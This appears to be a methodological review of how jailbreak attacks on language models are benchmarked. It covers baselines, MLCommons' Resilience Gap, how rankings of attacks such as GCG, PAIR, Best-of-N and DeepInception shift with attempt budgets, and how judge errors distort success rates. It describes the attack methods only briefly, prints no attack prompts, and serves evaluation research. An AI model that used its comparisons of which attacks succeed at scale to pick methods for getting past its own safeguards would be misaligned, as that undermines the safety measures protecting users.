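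*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested seven attacks on different lists of 50 to 200 requests. Without an attack, 11% of the requests in GCG's list succeeded, compared with 5% of those in AutoDAN's. The paper therefore advises readers to compare each attack with its own baseline and not with the other attacks.

A difference from the baseline can also conceal opposite effects, as it did in Chu and colleagues' overall rates. Let $b$ be the baseline rate, $g$ the success rate under attack for requests that failed without one, and $r$ the rate for requests that succeeded without one. The attack then changes the success rate by

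$$\underbrace{(1-b)\,g}_{\text{new successes}} - \underbrace{b\,(1-r)}_{\text{lost successes}}.$$

The change in success rate is negative if the attack loses more successes than it gains. When the same requests are tested with and without the attack, researchers can report the gains and losses separately.

### The Resilience Gap in the MLCommons benchmark

The consortium MLCommons built its jailbreak benchmark around this difference, which it calls the Resilience Gap. The gap is the rate of safe responses without attacks minus the rate with attacks, so a positive gap means the attacks made a system less safe. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) used 264 unmodified requests, called seeds, with 24 in each of 11 hazard categories.

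MLCommons chose the seeds from about 12,000 public prompts. It sent the prompts to 12 models and kept the ones that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It then took the 75 remaining prompts in each category that the most models answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of these that were clear, direct and easy to transform. The seeds are therefore not a random sample of each hazard.

The developers implemented 12 attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but excluded one from the results because the judge could not assess it properly. They tested eight open-weight models: three smaller ones (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five others (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). Each model received the seeds both unchanged and transformed by the attacks, with the same generation settings.

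| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
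| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The direct-request rates vary much more than the rates under attack, so the size of the gap depends mostly on the baseline. Violent crimes have the largest gap, even though their unsafe rate under attack is among the lowest. MLCommons suggests that the attacks disguise requests that systems would otherwise recognise and refuse, and therefore most affect the hazards that systems refuse most often.

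Sampling error could explain the negative gap for sexual content. With 24 seeds and eight systems, the baseline has 192 responses, of which 39 were unsafe. Even if those responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 5.7 points, more than twice the gap. The attacks may also have prevented some unsafe responses that the seeds drew on their own. If success under attack were unrelated to success without one, the attacks would have added about 14 points of new successes and removed about 17 points of existing ones.

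Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, also had negative gaps. A system may fail to decode a transformed request, or it may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse the request regardless of its content. MLCommons adds that the judge may misread a disguised response. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A system can have a negative gap and still be vulnerable to a particular attack, because the benchmark averages over all 11. If a system gave unsafe responses to 11% of unchanged requests, 5% under each of ten attacks and 60% under the last, its average under attack would be 10%. Its gap would be −1 point, but an attacker who knew the best method would succeed most of the time. Across the eight systems, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with less than 15% for several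 other categories. MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it applied to which seeds, so readers cannot check whether these categories were tested on equally hard requests.

To assign grades, the benchmark divides each system's unsafe rate by that of a reference system, the second-best of the three smaller models without attacks. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". "Excellent" instead requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. Dividing the rates cancels a change in difficulty that multiplies every system's rate by the same factor, but not one that affects some systems more than others.

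The gap is also hard to compare between releases. MLCommons introduced it in version 0.5, when all 39 models tested scored worse under attack and the average gap for text systems was 19.8 points. The average fell to 7.57 in version 1.0, but the systems, seeds, attacks and judge had all changed, so the fall is not evidence that models became safer. The three smaller systems in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. Much of the fall may therefore reflect a different mix of target models.

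### Attacks that reuse what they learn

Even when two attacks run on the same targets, each attack's outcomes on different targets may not be independent. Some methods solve the easy targets first and use what they find as a starting point for the hard ones. Success on a hard target then depends on which easy targets were in the set and when the attack reached them. Without the easy targets, the method might do worse on the hard ones.

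Reuse also makes the usual margins of error too small. Suppose a method has a 60% chance in each run of discovering something that breaks all 50 hard targets, and otherwise breaks none. Its expected success rate is 60%, and the standard formula for 50 independent targets would give a standard error of 7 percentage points. The true standard error for one run is 49 points, because every target succeeds or fails together. A McNemar test on those targets would also be misleading, because one discovery could make two methods' results differ on dozens of targets. The researcher should repeat the whole run several times and treat each run as one observation.

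Li and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking every request separately, with no transfer between requests. They chose nanoGCG over the original GCG code for the same reason.

Reusing what an attack learned from earlier targets is legitimate if the claim is about breaking a whole set of targets, since a real attacker could do the same. The report should then state the order of the targets and how the researcher chose it. If the order was random, running the attack in several orders will show how much order matters. If the targets went from easy to hard, the report should explain how the researcher measured difficulty and count that measurement toward the budget. Running the attack again with a fresh start for each target would show how much of its success comes from reuse. In a comparison with another attack, both should have the same total budget for the set and the same opportunity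 to learn from earlier targets.

To measure how the method performs on new targets, a researcher should train it on a separate set of targets and freeze it during the test. The report should identify the targets in both sets, state the resources used for training, and explain how the researcher removed near-duplicates. A random split of AdvBench, for example, would probably put requests for bomb-making instructions in both sets.

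Researchers also need to tune an attack's settings on different prompts from the ones they use to test it. Beyer and colleagues recommend that datasets include a small development set for tuning and that researchers base their main claims on the full benchmark. MLCommons tuned its attacks on about 15 prompts that it did not use in the final test. However, Qwen 2.5 7B was both one of the three models used for tuning and one of the eight systems tested, and one attack also used it to generate prompts. MLCommons acknowledges that this may have made Qwen's Resilience Gap too large. Using separate prompts for tuning does not prevent this bias, so researchers should also name every model used to build or tune an attack.

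## How the number of attempts interacts with difficulty

The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the researcher allows more attempts, even if both attacks run on the same requests, against the same model and with the same judge. This happens because extra attempts help much more on some requests than on others.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single attempt succeeds on request $i$. If attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^K$, so the expected success rate over $n$ requests is

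$$\text{ASR@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

In an invented example, attack A has a 10% chance of success on every request. Attack B has a 50% chance on 30% of the requests and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 19% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 30% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 30% |

B leads for the first two attempts and A leads from the third onwards, so B is the better choice for an attacker with one attempt per request and A is better for an attacker with ten.

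B does badly at ten attempts because its chances of success are concentrated on a few requests. If each request had the same 15% chance per attempt, B would have reached 80%. For a given average single-attempt success rate, repeated attempts break the most requests when all requests are equally hard, because further attempts on a request that is already broken are wasted.

The number of attempts also determines which requests can separate two attacks. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the chance of success from about 10% to 63% on a request with $p = 1\%$. The same increase makes almost no difference at $p = 50\%$, where 10 attempts are nearly always enough, or at $p = 0.01\%$, where 100 attempts succeed only about 1% of the time. A target set that separates attacks well at one attempt may therefore be too easy to separate them at 100.

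### Why the hardest requests govern large budgets

Real requests do not fall neatly into two groups. A common way to describe their spread is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the single-attempt success rate. To find the share of requests still unbroken after $K$ attempts, average $(1-p)^K$ over this distribution. The extra factor simply adds $K$ to $\beta$, which gives

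$$1-\text{ASR@}K = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

for large $K$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers.

The hardest requests determine the exponent of $K$. After $K$ attempts, most requests with $p$ well above $1/K$ have been broken, and most with $p$ well below $1/K$ have not. The share of a Beta distribution that lies below $1/K$ is proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$ when $K$ is large, so a small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success probabilities near zero.

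With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, for example, the attack succeeds on 9% of requests after one attempt, 41% after ten, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000. When the number of attempts is large, each tenfold increase divides the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded by about 2.5. If every request had the same 9% chance of success per attempt, the attack would still have failed on fewer than one in 10,000 requests after 100 attempts.

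When both attacks follow this model, the one with the larger $\alpha$ eventually has the higher success rate as attempts increase, even if it starts with a much lower one. Under the model, every request has some chance of success, so it cannot describe attack B in the example, which has no chance on 70% of requests. An experiment with a limited number of attempts cannot distinguish those requests from very hard ones.

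### Tests of the power law

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to explain a puzzle in the Best-of-N results. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts, yet the average over 159 HarmBench requests improved only as a power law on most models. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. The Beta distribution meets this condition with $b = \alpha$. Their law strictly describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken once success is close to 100%.

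Llama 3 8B was an exception because its results improved faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that Best-of-N broke every request on this model within the sampling budget, which left no tail of extremely hard requests. They also showed that estimating the exponent by fitting the distribution of $p$ gives about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the success curve. However, they tested this on simulated data built to follow a power law, so the test does not show that real attacks follow one.

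Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested the Beta model on real attacks in January 2026. They ran three attacks on two models with two judges, fitted $\alpha$ to 100 attempts per request, and predicted success at 1,000 attempts from

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

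The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, so it misses much of the later growth.

Their measurements show the same kind of reversal as the one between A and B. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes of the Best-of-N kind had a lower success rate at one attempt than ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that is added to the request. By 15 attempts the text changes were ahead, and at 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Going from 200 attempts to 1,000 reduced the unbroken share from 17% to 7% for the text changes, but only from 33% to 25% for ADV-LLM, corresponding to exponents of about 0.51 and 0.18.

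Feng and colleagues say that success grows quickly when $\alpha$ is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly. Cutting the share of unbroken requests from 20% to 5% takes four times as many attempts if $\alpha = 1$ and 16 times as many if $\alpha = 0.5$. As they caution, the fitted values describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, so a curve fitted to an easy set is of little use for predicting results on a hard one.

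A third study, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), disputes the power law itself. It borrows a model from the physics of glasses, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier. Each request has its own baseline barrier, each random variation of the request adds another, and the chance of a harmful response falls exponentially with their combined height. The average success probability of a request then roughly follows a log-normal distribution. This distribution has fewer extremely small values than a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising slowly as attempts increase.

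Biroli tested this in September 2026 on AdvBench requests, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. This is evidence against a fixed power law, but not necessarily against the Beta model, because the exponent in that model's exact formula also changes when $K$ is small. For example, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 50$, the exponent rises from 0.1 at two attempts to 2.0 at 100.

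Better evidence comes from fitting both models on up to 100 variations and extrapolating to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the barrier model's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. On the smaller Qwen model, the barrier and Beta models were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Extrapolating tenfold is therefore probably safe with either one, but a ranking at 10,000 attempts should be measured rather than extrapolated.

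The number of requests also matters. On a finite set, the last unbroken request eventually determines the whole curve, and the probability that it stays unbroken falls exponentially with more attempts. Biroli argues that this explains an exponential speed-up reported in earlier work. If so, the speed-up would be a property of the request set, not the target model. The same effect may explain the Llama 3 8B exception.

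All three studies assume that attempts on a request are independent. That is reasonable for random variations but not for attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which use earlier attempts to choose later ones. Biroli explicitly excludes those attacks. For them, the curve of success rate against number of attempts has to be measured.

### One response against 392

A published comparison of GCG with an attack called Generation Exploitation shows how much the number of attempts can contribute to a result. Generation Exploitation samples many responses to a request under different randomness settings. Its developers reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

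Chouldechova and colleagues traced how each success rate came about. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, and the model then gave one response to the final prompt. Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best of the 392 for the judge. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. If all requests were equally hard, a 0.56% chance per response would be enough for Generation Exploitation to reach 89%.

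The two rates therefore estimate different things, and neither attack has been shown to be stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on the best of 392 of the prompts it produced during optimization. This would be fairer, but successive GCG prompts resemble one another, so 392 of them may amount to fewer than 392 independent attempts.

They also repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses per request under every setting. The single-response success rate was about 20% and hardly changed between settings, except at the highest temperatures. That is below GCG's 31%, so GCG might have had the higher success rate if each attack had been allowed only one response, though the figures come from separate experiments.

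The success rate for the best of 49 responses, by contrast, rose with temperature. At low temperatures the model behaved like attack B, with a substantial chance of success on some requests and almost none on the others. Higher temperatures lowered the chance on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, which made the model more like attack A. The average chance of success hardly changed, but repeated sampling could succeed on many more requests.

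### Resampling unchanged requests as a baseline

Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on Llama 2 7B with about 50 attempts per request. The best attack had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Their baseline was 31%, from single responses to the unchanged requests. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% by sampling 50 responses to each unchanged request, which is a fairer baseline because the number of attempts is similar. The attacks may therefore have added much less than the original baseline suggested, but this does not show that they were useless, because the judges differed and many of the requests were barely harmful.

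Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect on 50 AdvBench requests, which are harder to get Llama 2 to answer when sent unchanged. According to their scoring model, no request succeeded with one response, but 50% did with 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8. An informal manual check gave about 42%. None of the eight attacks they tested exceeded 30% with the same requests, target model and scoring model, but those attacks generated at most 25 responses per request.

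Resampling the unchanged request is a much weaker baseline on some models. Hughes and colleagues jailbroke Gemini 1.5 Pro on only about 7% of requests by sending each one unchanged 500 times, so resampling would explain little of an attack's high success rate on that model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new attack scored on the best of its $K$ responses clearly beat the best of $K$ responses to the unchanged request. They suggest Best-of-N as a stricter comparison.

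### A lead that became a deficit

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing the number of attempts allowed. One attack, DeepInception, places the request inside a fictional story. The other, rewriting, has the target model rephrase the request repeatedly.

| | Original set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting | Revised set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
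| Responses per request | | 1 | up to 25 | | 5 | up to 5 |
| Separate searches | | – | 5 | | – | 1 |
| ASR | | 32% | 64% | | 66% | 16% |

Rewriting went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit. The change in DeepInception's success rate fits the formula for repeated attempts. If all requests had been equally hard, a 32% chance of success per response would have given an 85% chance of at least one success in five responses. The observed rate was lower, at 66%, as expected when some requests are much harder than others.

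The fall in rewriting's success rate is harder to interpret because the researchers reduced the number of responses and the number of searches together. Each search starts from a different version of the request, so cutting four searches also removed four starting points. Running five searches of one round each, or one search of 25 rounds, would help separate the two effects. If all requests were equally hard, five independent searches with a 16% chance each would succeed 58% of the time. This is close to the original 64%, so the loss of searches could account for most of the fall.

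The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because the comparison used only 50 requests and no repeated runs. The revised comparison also did not equalise effort, since rewriting still required extra calls to rephrase prompts and check for refusals.

### Budgets counted in responses

The obvious unit for matching budgets is the response, but an attack may generate more responses than it selects from. In the original set-up, rewriting generated up to 25 responses per request across five searches and selected only from the final response of each search. A budget could count all the generated responses or only the five final ones, and counting all of them better reflects how much access the attack had to the target model.

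Limiting the number of judged responses favours attacks that do most of their searching before the final response. GCG can refine a prompt over hundreds of steps and still count as one attempt, whereas Best-of-N uses one attempt for each variation it tries.

Sampling another response to the same prompt can also be less useful than trying a new prompt. Biroli varied the two separately and found them about equally useful at first, but extra responses to the same prompt then brought diminishing returns. He estimated from fitted values that this happened at roughly six to nine responses for two Qwen models. The results of 100 attempts could therefore differ depending on whether they consist of one response to each of 100 prompts or ten responses to each of ten prompts.

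### Budgets counted in target-model calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting every response the target model generates, whether or not it reaches the final judge. All attacks without access to the model's internals have to call the target model, and anyone can count these calls. Calls are also limited in practice, because providers restrict how often customers can use a model and may suspend accounts that repeatedly send harmful requests.

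In August 2026, He and colleagues compared 11 attacks with up to 100 calls per request. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which uses another language model to search for a working prompt, succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests at five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. At 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The gap at five calls is clear, but the gap at 100 calls is only nine requests and could be due to chance.

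Some attacks run out of attempts before they reach the limit. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, succeeded on 62% of requests with a single call using one template, and it stayed ahead of PAIR and Best-of-N through the first ten calls. But it has only eight templates, and the experimenters ran each one once without random sampling, so its success rate could not rise after the eighth call.

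Counting only calls to the target favours attacks that run their computation on other models. ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite and reframe requests, averaged 98.7% success over five target models with only 3.9 target calls per request, but it can call that language model many times before sending anything to the target. He and colleagues therefore report those calls separately, and they found that no attack that relied on another language model was the most efficient on both counts at every success level. An attack optimised entirely on a substitute model would look even more efficient by target calls, however much computation it used.

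### Budgets counted in computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the floating-point operations (FLOPs) used by every model in the attack. Processing $L$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ FLOPs. An attempt with a fixed template needs a response from the target model, and PAIR also needs a call to the model that writes its prompts. A GCG step tests 128 candidate prompts and computes a gradient, which together take roughly 50 times as much computation on the target model as a template attempt.

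The table gives their results for one version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs) per request.

| Attack | ASR after ten steps | Computation to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 75% | 79.9 TFLOPs |
| Randomly chosen templates | 67% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
| GCG | 52% | 521.2 TFLOPs |

PAIR succeeds most often within ten steps, but the templates reach 50% success with about half as much computation as PAIR. GCG comes last by either measure, and its disadvantage looks far larger when attacks are compared by computation.

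The compute totals may be too low because they appear to leave out the judge, even though the paper's formula includes it. One judgement by an 8-billion-parameter model reading about 2,000 tokens should take around 32 TFLOPs, yet the reported total for the templates to reach 50% success on the smallest model tested is 8.2 TFLOPs. Adding the same judging compute to every attempt would lower PAIR's compute per attempt relative to the templates' and could narrow the gap between the two methods.

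Counting FLOPs favours templates and random variations, which need no gradients or second model. It also includes computation on a substitute model, which an attack could otherwise leave out of its total. But outsiders can only estimate FLOPs for closed models, and He and colleagues object that equal computation may involve very different numbers of calls to the target. An attacker may reach a commercial service's limit on calls long before running out of computation, whereas a downloaded model has no such limit.

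Papers define "query" differently. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a whole GCG step as one query, including its 128 candidates. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for running attacks, counts each pass through the model as a query, so the same step would count as more than a hundred.

*AdversariaLLM* records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs, and separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample responses to it. GCG uses most of its resources on the search, while Best-of-N uses most of them on sampling. The separation matters when an attacker can reuse a prompt, because the search happens once but sampling happens with every use. Measuring elapsed time favours attacks that can run many attempts in parallel, and the result depends on the hardware.

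No unit of budget is neutral between attacks, so a comparison should measure budget in the resource that limits the attacker it describes. Plotting success against budget is better than reporting success at a single budget, because the curve shows where the ranking of attacks changes. Researchers can plot these curves in several units from one experiment if they log every attempt, its outcome and the resources it used.

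## How judging errors distort results on hard targets

Even if a judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every set of requests, it inflates the success rate most where real successes are rare. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

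$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\,\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

The table applies this to a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 5% |
| Real successes counted | 54% | 4.5% |
| Failures counted as successes | 4% | 9.5% |
| Reported ASR | 58% | 14% |
| False share of the counted successes | 7% | 68% |

The reported rate is almost right on the easy set but nearly three times the true rate on the hard one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that raw scores are generally too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For this judge, the errors cancel only at a true rate of 50%.

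If the judge has the same error rates for two attacks, it will still rank them correctly on average on shared requests, but it adds false successes to both rates and shrinks the gap between them. The gap is multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If one attack truly succeeds on 10% of hard requests and another on 5%, their expected measured rates are 18% and 14%, so an attack that is twice as successful looks only about 30% better.

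### When the judge makes more mistakes on one attack

Suppose attacks A and B truly succeed on the same 5 of 100 hard requests. The judge counts 90% of real successes for either attack, but it wrongly accepts 2% of A's failed responses and 20% of B's, perhaps because B produces more confusing text. The expected measured success rates are 6.4% for A and 23.5% for B. On an easy set with 60% true success, the same error rates would give 54.8% and 62%, a much smaller gap, because there are fewer failures to misjudge.

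Testing both attacks on identical requests does not remove this bias, because the judge's mistakes depend on the responses. A paired test can even make the false result look more convincing. In this example, B alone would appear to succeed on about 19 of the hard requests and A alone on about two. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.0002 for this split, although the attacks are equally strong.

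A judge can distort a comparison between two target models even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the attack's true success rate is 50% on each model and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first model and mostly false successes on the second.

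*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that judges' errors vary in this way. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had counted as successes. The responses came from four open-weight models under direct requests and four attacks. The labellers considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper prints 78%, apparently having swapped two percentages. The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to direct requests was as low as 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and reached 58% for a larger Gemma model.

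The paper concludes that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip, but this applies to the difficult cases in its sample, which left out the many plain refusals that the first judge had correctly rejected. Judging errors can still change how attacks rank. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, meaning the share of its counted successes that were real, Best-of-N fell from the highest rate to the lowest in one comparison. This correction is rough because it ignores real successes that the judge missed. It may also be too harsh on an attack with several counted responses to a request, since only one of them has to be real.

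Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to false positives because it tries so many responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 independent failures on each. The hardest requests are the most affected because an attack that stops at the first counted success makes the most attempts on them.

### Disagreement does not show which judge is right

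The table gives the results of Nguyen and colleagues' eight attacks under each of their three judges, averaged over the three target models.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
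| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful example answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The translation attack ranks first under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the scoring model, which follows StrongREJECT's written criteria. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 translation responses selected for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule counts them as successes even though they give the attacker nothing useful.

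For translation, reading the responses gives a good reason to distrust the keyword rule. The scores alone would not, because two judges may define success differently, or define it the same way and make different mistakes. DeepInception, the fictional-story attack, scores zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the scoring model. The classifier may miss harmful content in fiction, or the scoring model may score fiction too high. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the scoring model against human labels, and the same model also guided PAIR. Agreement between judges would not show that they are right either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

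Human labels can settle whether a judge is right, at least for a stated definition of success. Souly and colleagues collected them for 1,361 responses and found that a keyword rule overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule's ranking of jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to put them in the wrong order. The StrongREJECT rubric's correlation was 0.85, but a different language model applied the rubric than in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

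### A poor answer can look like resistance

In 2024, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to see how jailbreaks affect a model's ability to answer, separately from its willingness to do so. In the first, they applied 37 jailbreaks to their 313 requests and sent the results to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Dolphin complies with or without a jailbreak, so a lower score for one jailbreak should mean worse answers. The jailbreaks that most often got GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B to comply tended to score lower on Dolphin.

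The second experiment applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and sent the altered questions to GPT-4o. The questions gave the model no reason to refuse, but the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals again tended to lower its scores.

Part of this relationship may arise because the researchers measured compliance by keyword matching, which can count nonsense as compliance. A jailbreak that garbles the request could therefore appear to overcome refusals while also lowering the quality of the answers. Jailbreaks also don't necessarily reduce ability, since PAIR and persuasion scored well under a rubric that requires both compliance and a good answer.

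Judging errors affect how difficult a request appears. In a hypothetical example, attack C overcomes more refusals than attack D but degrades the model's answers more.

| | Simple requests | Demanding requests |
|---|---|---|
| C: model complies | 90% | 90% |
| C: compliant answer is good | 90% | 10% |
| C: success under a strict judge | 81% | 9% |
| D: model complies | 60% | 60% |
| D: compliant answer is good | 90% | 60% |
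| D: success under a strict judge | 54% | 36% |

When the judge requires a good answer, C scores higher than D on simple requests and lower on demanding ones. The demanding requests seem harder to jailbreak with C, although the model refuses them no more often than the simple ones. If the judge checked only for refusals, C would lead by 30 points on both kinds of request.

The result that matters depends on the claim being made. A developer testing refusal training may care mainly about whether the model complies, while someone assessing how much an attacker could gain needs to know whether the answer is usable. Reporting refusal and answer quality separately would serve both.

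### Judges tested where successes are rare

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers in which researchers attacked language models to test their safety. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left it to the judge.

They also ran eight judges on identical responses. For GCG, one researcher labelled all 1,040 responses from two Llama models and found 48 successes, a true rate of 4.6% by that person's criteria. The table shows the calculated results that five of the judges would report for both models together.

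| Judge | Successes missed | Failures counted | Reported ASR | False share of the counted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 18% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 78% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.5% | 17% |

The keyword rule wrongly counted only 2.7% of the failures as successes, but real successes were so rare that these errors made up 40% of the successes it counted. A reported success rate close to the human one doesn't guarantee that the individual judgments are accurate. The moderation tool's rate was closer than the keyword rule's, but only because it missed most of the real successes and counted false ones in their place.

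Errors also depended on the target model and the topic. The HarmBench classifier gave a higher success rate on Llama 2 than on Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while the moderation tool gave the reverse (3.5% against 7.7%). Only the second difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. The classifier had missed many Llama 3 responses containing misinformation, and the moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

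Large differences between attacks depended less on the choice of judge. Under all eight judges, GCG scored far below a method that removes refusals by altering the model's internal activity, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

A judge can have high overall accuracy even when many of the successes it counts are false. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* tested six judges on 330 responses that contained no explicit refusal, 73 of which humans had labeled as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 78% for calling every response a failure, but only 64.7% of the successes it counted were real.

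### Validating judges by attack, model and difficulty

If the error rates are known, researchers can solve the opening formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For the judge in the first table, this corrects the reported 14% to 5%. But on hard targets, the correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed FPR. If the FPR is really 15% for one attack and the researcher assumes 10%, the corrected rate will be about 11% instead of 5%, making the attack look about twice as successful as it is.

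*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same judge error rates for both models can reverse a comparison. Fiedler compared two language models on exam questions, using judges that distinguished right from wrong biology answers much better for one model than for the other. Applying one model's error rates to both gave the less accurate model a confident lead. The study did not involve jailbreaks, but the same formula applies.

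Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target model and attack. An accuracy figure from another study is a poor substitute because accuracy varies between studies. The HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 88.3% of one set of responses in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* and on 82.0% in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), compared with 45% in the worst case above.

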